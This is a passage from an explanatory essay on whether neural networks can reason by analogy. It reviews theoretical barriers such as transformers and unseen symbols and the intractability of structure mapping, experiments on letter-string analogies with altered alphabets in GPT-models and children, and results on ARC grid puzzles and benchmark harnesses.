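Here f̂(x) is the network's output for the string x, f\*(z) is the correct label of its template, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where c is another constant. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common filler appears in an example. If two wildcards are filled evenly from 1,000 names, each name appears in 2 examples out of 1,000, and ρ is 500. With only ten names, ρ is 5, and the bound stays loose however many examples there are. Li and Webb's experiments also suggest that diversity matters, since their networks developed a signal for roles only when the training tokens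 were varied enough.

The theorem applies to an idealised transformer with a single, infinitely wide layer, in which training adjusts only the final weights. It also assumes that no string matches two templates. In experiments, ordinary small transformers also learned to handle unseen symbols, but they needed a surprising amount of data for such simple tasks. Each attention head compares tokens using a matrix M. Replacing M with M + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number, reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. The added term feeds the table of matching tokens more directly into the comparison.

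Copying an unseen symbol is harder than classifying it, because the right output is a token that the network has never had to produce. Suppose training contains A → A, B → B and C → C, and the test is D. As embeddings get longer, the first steps of training still improve the answers for A, B and C, but the improvement for D tends to zero. Long random embeddings are nearly at right angles, so changes that help A, B and C hardly affect D. The cause is much the same as in Marcus's example, although the network is now a transformer.

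Adding a second trainable number to each head solves the problem by letting the head pass on a scaled copy of a token. Putting both numbers in every head of GPT-2 adds 288 parameters to its 117 million. The modified model also predicted Wikipedia text slightly better. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small dataset and from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one.

The failure at copying is not a firm barrier. The proof covers only an attention layer in the earliest phase of training, and ordinary training may produce the remedy. Some heads in pretrained GPT-2 already have weights that resemble the added aI. Chatbots also rarely process a wholly new token, because they split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces.

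The theorems have little bearing on vague concepts, because a string either matches a template or doesn't. For example, iijjkk doesn't match αβγ, the template for abc. The proofs therefore don't establish whether a transformer can learn to extend the concept of "letter" to "group of letters".

### The cost of finding the best match

Even a system that represents relations perfectly has to find the right mapping between source and target. In Gentner's theory, each item in one description may correspond to at most one item in the other, and if two relations correspond, the items they relate must correspond too. By her principle of systematicity, the best consistent mapping is the one that preserves the most higher-order relations.

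If both descriptions have n items, the number of possible mappings, including partial and inconsistent ones, is

Σ (from k = 0 to n) of C(n, k)² · k!

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For n = 2, this gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. For n = 6, it gives 13,327, and for n = 18 there are more mappings than seconds since the birth of the universe, as van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, point out.

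A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Eighteen playing cards have more than six thousand trillion possible orders, yet anyone can sort them without trying every order. But structure mapping is also NP-hard, which is a much stronger property. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. A quick method for any NP-hard problem would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

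NP-hardness is believed to rule out a quick method that finds the best mapping for every possible pair of descriptions. Some pairs may still be easy, and van Rooij and colleagues investigated what makes them so. They looked for methods whose running time has the form f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, k measures some feature of the input that stays small, and c is a constant. For example, a running time of 2ᵏ·n² is manageable for a description with 1,000 items if k is 3 (8 million steps), but hopeless if k is also 1,000.

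The number of objects is such a feature. Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system involves two objects on each side. A comparison between a composer's orchestra and a general's army involves six, and an early structure-mapping program took longer to process it. The program's developers suspected that this was because the descriptions were flat, meaning that they lacked relations nested inside other relations. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that avoiding flat descriptions does not make the problem tractable. They also proved that it remains intractable even when the depth of nesting, the number of things each relation connects and the repetition of relations are all limited at once. This undermines the idea that people can find analogies quickly simply because working memory restricts each relation to a few participants.

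*What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?* (Wareham, Evans and van Rooij, 2011) extended the analysis to the steps before and after matching. Finding the best source in memory is also intractable, and so is working out which set of conclusions is most relevant to the new problem. Retrieval can be hard even when memory contains only two cases. It becomes tractable if the cases have few objects or few relations, or if the stored cases are small and no relation recurs often in any description. Storing cases as compact summaries doesn't make retrieval tractable without a further restriction of this kind. Some psychologists had suggested that such summaries explain why experts retrieve useful cases quickly.

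All of this also applies to people, because NP-hardness is a property of the problem and brains have finite resources. The Radboud University thesis *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* considers the proposal that people cope by matching only a few objects at a time. This is plausible for puzzles but less obviously so for other kinds of analogy. In five sets of analogy experiments that Forbus and colleagues describe, the geometric problems averaged 2.5 objects, the moral dilemmas 16 and the physics problems 32. It is unclear whether 32 objects are few enough for the proposal to hold.

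People may also not find the best match. Most of Gick and Holyoak's volunteers who read the story about the general did not apply it to the tumour problem until they got a hint to use it. Similarly, the standard structure-mapping program usually runs in a fast mode that doesn't guarantee the best analogy. Wareham and colleagues warn that approximation doesn't always help, because many NP-hard problems also have no known fast method that guarantees a nearly optimal answer. But a method without guarantees can still work well on the cases that arise in practice.

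There is therefore a computational barrier to finding the optimal structure mapping for every input. People cannot do this, so if they count as generally intelligent, general intelligence cannot require it. They may rely on easy cases or settle for imperfect matches, and a network could in principle do the same.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim about learning itself in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If the proof worked, it would also cover learned analogy.

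The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, with a description no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains those that would be human-like in s. The requirement is a very low bar for human-like AI. The program only has to beat |B_s|/|B|, the score for choosing at random, by a margin ε(n). If 2 out of 10 behaviours are human-like, it must be right more than 20% of the time. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The probability that the search finds such a program may also shrink, within the same limit.

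According to the Ingenia theorem, even this is intractable. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of sample bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which is true is known to be intractable in general, on standard assumptions. But if Dr. Ingenia had a quick learning method, she could solve this intractable problem by running the method on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance.

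Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, while the formal proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. A learning method might work for human behaviour and fail on the artificial distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

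Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players mostly follow the rules of chess, and people writing sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. The proof does not use this structure. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then imply that networks cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which they have done well since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

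This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. The theorem still implies that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists have known something close to that since 1984. A report on a talk by van Rooij, published on the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), is more careful. It describes learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real networks do come with such assumptions. These inductive biases, such as the shared weight in the copying example, favour some rules over others.

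The theorem's defenders could try to show that at least part of human behaviour is impossible to learn. For instance, people can follow the steps of an encryption procedure, whose results nobody can predict from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that training data containing their intermediate steps could make the task much easier to learn. Leaving out those steps, or a secret key, would make the task unlearnable but also unnatural. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. That question is still open, and answering it mathematically would require a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

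Side by side, the arguments and proofs support much narrower limits than "neural networks cannot do this in full":

| Result | Main assumptions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without symbol structures don't explain why human thought is systematic (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | A network that has such structures counts as a symbol system | Neither barrier |
| Networks don't extend copying beyond the training space (Marcus) | Separate weights for each input; a feature absent from training | Barrier in principle for that design; shared weights remove it |
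| Distributed representations are insufficient (Forbus and colleagues) | The methods of 2017; the aim is to explain human cognition | Neither; evidence of inefficiency |
| Fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols (Boix-Adserà and colleagues) | Templates made only of wildcards; usual random start and training | Barrier in principle for that type of network |
| Transformers can label strings of unseen symbols (Boix-Adserà and colleagues) | Idealised one-layer network; exact templates; plentiful, varied data | Neither; refutes a general barrier for exact patterns |
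| Transformers fail to copy unseen symbols (Boix-Adserà and colleagues) | Attention layer only; very long embeddings; start of training | Neither in general; one extra number per head removes the failure |
| Optimal structure mapping is NP-hard (van Rooij and colleagues) | P ≠ NP, the standard unproved conjecture; best answer required for every input | Cost barrier, for people as well as networks |
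| Learning human-like AI from data is intractable (*Reclaiming AI*) | Data may follow any distribution that is quick to sample | Cost barrier for arbitrary data; neither for human behaviour |

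## Letter-string analogies and the dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have mainly used letter strings to test and debate whether language models can apply a relation to unfamiliar material. The dispute began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that it matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems they gave it. GPT-3 was not trained on these tasks and saw no solved examples, a condition called zero-shot. Holyoak, a psychologist, also ran the tumour experiment, and Webb later helped find the symbolic heads in Llama.

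### GPT-3 against college students

One of the tasks used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Other rules repeat a digit or shuffle the same three digits from row to row, and a problem can combine up to three rules. The task copies the structure of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test that uses shapes. Webb and colleagues invented the digit version for their study, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

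GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. When GPT-3 had to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list, its odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.88 times the students' odds. For example, if the students got 60% right, GPT-3 would get about 74%.

Progressions, which depend on the order of the digits, lowered GPT-3's performance much more than the students'. On problems with two rules, the presence of a progression multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. A solver who gets 90% of the other problems right would fall to 79% with the students' multiplier and to 39% with GPT-3's. Webb and colleagues considered this pattern human-like because people also find progressions harder. But the larger effect on GPT-3 suggests that it had a particular weakness with order,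 and later experiments also suggest this.

The letter-string problems use six kinds of change: the last letter moves forward in the alphabet, the first letter moves back, the string gains a letter, a repeated letter disappears, the right letter replaces a wrong one, or the letters are put in alphabetical order. Harder problems also complicate the target in up to three ways, such as doubling the letters, reversing their order or replacing them with numbers. In one of the hardest, the solver must change llxkkxjjxiix in the way that abc changed to abd. The letters in this target are in reverse order and doubled, with an irrelevant x after each pair.

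GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on letter-string problems too. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs, mostly because of the problems without a twist. Each added twist roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' by about a third. GPT-3 also did worse without the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" and when the problem was written as a full sentence, though its scores stayed within the students' range.

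### A shuffled alphabet

Unlike digit matrices, letter strings had been in print since the 1980s, so GPT-3 might have remembered similar problems. Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that nobody can claim zero-shot reasoning without ruling this out, and tried to get around the problem by shuffling the alphabet:

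xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose that bfzt changes to bfzn in this alphabet. What does pdic become?

1. Find bfzt in the alphabet. The four letters are neighbours, in that order.
2. Compare the two source strings. Only the last letter changes, from t to n, and n comes right after t.
3. Find pdic. These letters are neighbours too, so they match bfzt one by one, and c has the same role as t.
4. Replace c with the letter right after it, which is s. The answer is pdis.

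A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet answers pdid, and one who copies the change literally answers pdin.

Hodel and West also made their problems harder by using steps of two letters, so that the last letter of bfzt changes to j and pdic becomes pdie. They gave 121 students 18 problems each, some with the ordinary alphabet and some with the shuffled one, and the students' accuracy stayed at a similar level throughout. With the shuffled alphabet and the longer steps, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. The model did about as well as before at removing a repeated letter and at sorting. Hodel and West suggest that these two were easier because GPT-3 only has to delete or rearrange letters already in the string, whereas the others require picking a new letter from the alphabet.

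On five of the six kinds of change, GPT-3 also got significantly worse with the ordinary alphabet when the steps were longer, so the shuffled alphabet was not the only cause of the decline. A model that had learned the general idea of moving along a sequence should handle abcd changing to abcf. GPT-3 often failed, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar runs of letters.

Before the students took the test, Hodel and West showed their GPT-3 results to Webb, who expected people to find the altered problems much harder too. He was largely wrong, although participants in his later experiment did find steps of two harder than steps of one.

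### Moved letters, symbols and moved blanks

Hodel and West had changed two things at once and used a single shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were more systematic. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also replaced the letters with lists of symbols. They tested 263 people and three OpenAI models. These are the average scores over the ordinary and altered alphabets:

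| Solver | No twist | One twist | Two twists | Three twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

(The scores for two and three twists leave out symbols, as does GPT-3's score for one twist.)

On problems without a twist, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols. On the harder problems, both people and models did badly, and people's accuracy also fell substantially when a problem combined symbols with a twist. The usual summary of this research, that altered alphabets hurt models but not people, is accurate only for the simplest problems.

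Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original test. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but their participants did better on problems without added complications than the students in the first study. GPT-3's original lead may therefore have depended partly on who took the test, or on how the researchers ran it.

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking them which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even among symbols and moved letters, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 75% of the time when moved letters were involved. GPT-4, at least, could find the next letter when asked but still failed to use that relation in an analogy. In the word-analogy experiments, smaller models showed a similar gap between having a relation and applying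 it.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. GPT-4 got 81% of the original problems right and 79% when symbols replaced the digits. But when the blank moved from the last cell to a random one, its score dropped to 48%. A group of 301 people scored between 70% and 77% on all three versions.

Unfamiliar symbols did little harm on problems where order didn't matter. Lewis and Mitchell had left the progressions out of the symbol version because the symbols had no order. The result with the moved blank is harder to explain, because GPT-4 could read the layout well enough to name the blank's position in all nine trials. A blank in the last cell may be easier because the answer is then the natural continuation of the text, which a language model learns to produce. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to go back and fill a gap.

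### Is counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. In their view, the solver has to convert letters into positions. In the example above, the letters of bfzt are at positions 6 7 8 9, which change to 6 7 8 10, so pdic, at 21 22 23 24, should change to 21 22 23 25, or pdis. Language models were known to count badly, so they might fail at this step even if they reason well by analogy.

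To separate the two abilities, the team gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Nobody told it to use code or mentioned positions, but it typically wrote a program to look them up. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people, 99 of whom worked on problems with steps of one and another 97 on problems with steps of two. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, and the coding version got 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run any code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other feature of that version.

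Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering also helped, but it still did worse than people and worse than it did with code. In a separate check, GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, when they were at most two places apart. It was right 10.8% of the time, worse than guessing within that range.

The comparison with people is less precise than it sounds. According to a preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the researchers tested the version with code on only 120 problems, compared with 600 for GPT-4 alone, because they had to score its long answers by hand. When it gave no definite answer, they ran it again until it did. A test of 120 problems could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points.

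Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They say that a person needs to know only what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, not that b is the sixth letter or p the twenty-first, and the four-step solution above indeed contains no numbers. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the letter-string domain to exclude arithmetic, and that the code helped less with sorting and with replacing a wrong letter, where numbers are less useful.

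The code result is strong evidence against the idea that the model only imitated analogies from its training data. Memory can't explain why the same model succeeds with code and fails without it. The reply also points out that people often solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one, which is the point of an analogy. GPT-4 did this unprompted when it turned letters into numbers.

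The result also shows that the network by itself lacked something the task requires, though the two sides disagree about what. According to Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 used the code only to convert letters into positions. Lewis and Mitchell say the code also computed the differences between the numbers in the source and applied them to the target, which is a large part of solving the analogy. Even on their description, GPT-4 wrote the program and must have found the relation to do so, but it could not reliably apply the relation without outside help.

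Counting does not explain all the failures either. The bfzt problem has steps of one, so the solver only has to recognise that n comes next after t and find what comes next after c. In Lewis and Mitchell's check, an earlier version of GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. Counting better explains the failures on steps of two, but it does not explain why moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 percentage points in a task where it could easily locate the blank.

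People and models also took the test under different conditions. Lewis and Mitchell gave their participants 20 to 30 minutes for 14 problems and two attention checks, or one to two minutes each, and let them look back at the alphabet as often as they liked. The models had to answer at once. The comparison still has some value, because Webb and colleagues had made their original claim under the same condition. But a person who had to answer immediately might also do much worse with a shuffled alphabet.

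The reply therefore supports the claim for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, but not for GPT-4 on its own. Either way, the code result weakens the argument that neural networks cannot make analogies, because it suggests that an ordinary tool can make up for much of what the network lacks.

### Children with a secret code

In another experiment, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave five short problems in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models (*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, 2024). The alphabets were Latin, Greek and a list of keyboard symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. In the symbol version, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` should change to `~ {`. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and the symbols were a secret code.

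| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama did better than the children with the Latin alphabet, but every model did worse than the children with the symbols. This comparison is more informative than the one with adults, because adults are better at analogies than children, so a gap between adults and models could reflect overall skill. The children were weaker than GPT-4o on familiar letters, yet their performance didn't drop when the letters became unfamiliar.

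The researchers then tested the rules one at a time. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet. They had trouble with the symbol list when a rule required the previous item or the item two places on, and some also had trouble when it required the next item. This fits the earlier finding that Llama's internal signals were much clearer for sameness than for "next" and "previous". Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models need an ordering already stored in their weights and cannot build one from a list in the prompt.

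Claude 3.5's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. When the researchers asked it directly for the next or previous item, it did similarly well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. So it could read the order from the list when the question named the relation, but it had more trouble when it had to work out the relation from an example and then combine it with another rule. Its most common error was to apply only one of the two rules in a problem.

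The models' errors also differed from people's. If ab changes to ac, the literal answer for gh is gc, which copies the c. No adult or child gave literal answers, but such answers made up 5% to 21% of each model's total. However, the problem that combined "previous letter" with doubling was hard for nearly every group except the adults. The children got it right 38% of the time, GPT-4o 39% and Llama 44%.

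The procedure favoured the models in some ways. They were given a solved example, which the people were not. For the Greek problems, they were also given the letters' names (alpha, beta and so on), because they could produce the alphabet in that form. But the researchers capped each answer at ten tokens, which left no room to work through the steps, so the experiment measures only what these networks could do immediately.

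The results show no sign of a ceiling. Within each family of models, the newest and largest did best, and on the symbols in particular, larger models did markedly better than smaller ones. The researchers ask whether transfer to unfamiliar domains is what separates human intelligence from artificial general intelligence. The scores are evidence of a difference between children and the models of 2024, but answering the question for neural networks in general would take much more evidence.

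### Few results for newer models

GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are old models by 2026 standards, but researchers still use their scores. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, relies on Lewis and Mitchell for its conclusion that people are significantly better than language models at letter-string analogies.

The obvious next step is to test reasoning models, which are trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. They have been widely available since late 2024, but no arXiv preprint appears to report how they do with altered alphabets. My guess is that they would probably do much better than GPT-4, because writing out its reasoning already helped GPT-4, and a reasoning model has room to number the letters of a shuffled alphabet one by one. A good test would need new alphabets, because Hodel and West's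 alphabet has been public since 2023 and newer models may have been trained on problems that use it.

The nearest available evidence comes from Raven-style matrices in text form, which are related to the digit matrices. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two reasoning models on them. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6% right on a standard set and 17.0% on a harder one, which simulated uncertain perception among other things. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. So written reasoning did not make these models robust. But the harder set changes more than the symbols, so the drop cannot be compared directly with the effect of a shuffled alphabet. Both models also date from early 2025.

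Small models still have trouble going backwards, even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (September 2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a small Gemma model. After two examples, both largely solved "next letter" problems but did worse on "previous letter" problems. Gemma got the changed letter right in only 23.6% of the latter, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Stevenson and colleagues plausibly suggest that this weakness arises because language models learn by predicting what comes next, and so get far more practice going forwards.

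### An exact order and vague words

An altered alphabet is unfamiliar, but its concepts are still exact. In the shuffled alphabet, only s comes right after c, so "next letter" has no borderline cases. A model could pass every test of this kind and still misjudge whether an unusual act counts as harm. A model might also fail with shuffled letters but do well with "cup" or "harm", because it was trained on millions of sentences containing those words and never on the shuffled alphabet.

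The problems with twists are closer to analogies between vague concepts, since the solver may have to stretch "letter" to include "pair of letters". GPT-4 trailed people by 9 percentage points on problems with one twist and by 30 on problems with none. The smaller gap could mean GPT-4 was relatively good at stretching concepts, but low scores also leave less room for a gap.

Scoring is another obstacle. Webb and colleagues chose one correct answer to each problem by their own intuition, and Lewis and Mitchell kept those answers so that the results would be comparable. Yet in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, about 39% of people's errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. The interesting question about a puzzle like xyz is which of several defensible answers is the most satisfying, and right-or-wrong scoring can't capture that. Copycat did rate the coherence of its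 answers, using a measure called temperature.

A few of the original problems did use vague words. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does "cold cool warm" become? The expected answer is "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on problems of this type, although its results varied with the kind of change. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract notion of "next" that applied to temperatures as well as letters. But solving this problem only requires knowing that hot comes after warm, not deciding where cool ends and warm begins.

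## Grid puzzles and whether solvers use the intended concepts

The letter-string tests of GPT-3 reused six kinds of change, but every puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, has a new rule. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The pairs are the source of the analogy and the new grid is the target.

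One simple task uses pairs of 3-by-3 grids. The first grid has one grey cell in each row. In the second, each row is filled with one of three colours, depending on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Other tasks use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, because practice alone can produce a high score on a familiar one. Each task has its own rule, so remembered answers don't help, and it has too few pairs for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together or that one thing can be inside another. This account of the design comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet cofounded and which runs the official tests.

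### How the three versions fell

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored roughly 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models that answer without first working through the problem did badly and still do. In 2024, competitors raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024*. An important new technique, test-time training, adjusts a network's weights on the example pairs of the task it is about to solve. Shortly after the 2024 competition, an early version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort.

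ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several steps, and people need about five minutes for each one instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize recorded 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the main theme of the year between those results. In this loop, the system repeatedly proposes a program for the rule, checks it and revises it. One such loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per task, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, got 24%.

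ARC-AGI-3 replaced the pairs of grids with small video games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI score was about 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of the common failures is mistaking a new game for one the model knows from training, which is also an analogy, but one drawn from the wrong source.

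In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reports 99.9% for the same model. The scores differ because the model was run with different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

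So the 99.9% measures the model together with its maker's memory system, which makes a large difference to the score. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% rather than with the 99.9% used in a widely quoted comparison.

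The higher score is still a real result. When OpenAI tripled Sol's score in July by turning on similar settings, Chollet said that a harness with knowledge of the benchmark would not be allowed, but that general settings open to all customers were fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. These scores may no longer be the records, because by December 2026 OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

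### Right answers from unintended rules

High scores on visual analogies have misled researchers before. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset modelled on Raven's matrices, offers eight possible answers to each puzzle. Its makers produced the wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong ones might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the choices are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a network can pick the large black triangle without using the matrix. Researchers later showed that networks trained on the answer choices alone did far better than chance.

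ARC has no answer choices, so solvers can't use this shortcut. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, looked for other shortcuts by asking models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had reported that people solved 91% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

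In one task the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 and a human participant both stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. Models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Gemini's rule relied on the order of these digits. The rule fitted all the example pairs but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

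Such rules can also succeed by luck. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude listed the digits that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which was right.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended ones, unintended ones that still fit the examples, and wrong ones that don't. The last four columns of this table divide up each solver's correct grids:

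| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Excluding the unclear cases, people gave an unintended rule with 3.9% of their correct grids, so o3 relied on such rules about five times as often. o3 also produced more correct grids than people did, so the score alone is misleading.

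The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people who worked from digits might find the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, though the models' rules matched their grids in over 90% of the cases the team examined. Even so, nearly three-quarters of o3's correct answers in the table came with the concept the designers intended.

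With images, the models sometimes found the intended rule but failed because they couldn't see the puzzle properly. Without tools, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% with text to 5.6% with images, and the other two models did about as badly. When o3 could run Python code, its accuracy with images rose to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Accuracy can therefore understate a model's grasp of the concepts as well as overstate it.

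### Using the same rule twice

A solver that has really learned a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models on five further tasks. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

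GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids in ARC-AGI-1's public training set. But the five models did all five further jobs correctly on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 new tasks the team made by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring all five jobs to be right on the same task. A model that does each job correctly 85% of the time would get all five right on only 44% of tasks if its errors were independent. The study has no human scores for the five jobs, so it can't show how far the models fall short of people. Some of the failures look like unreliability, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

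The researchers put more weight on self-contradiction. When a model had written a correct program but failed another job, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The figure is low largely because an answer that breaks the rule will nearly always conflict with a program that follows it. Still, the result shows that a model can write a rule correctly and then break it, which is evidence against treating a correct program as proof that the model has the concept.

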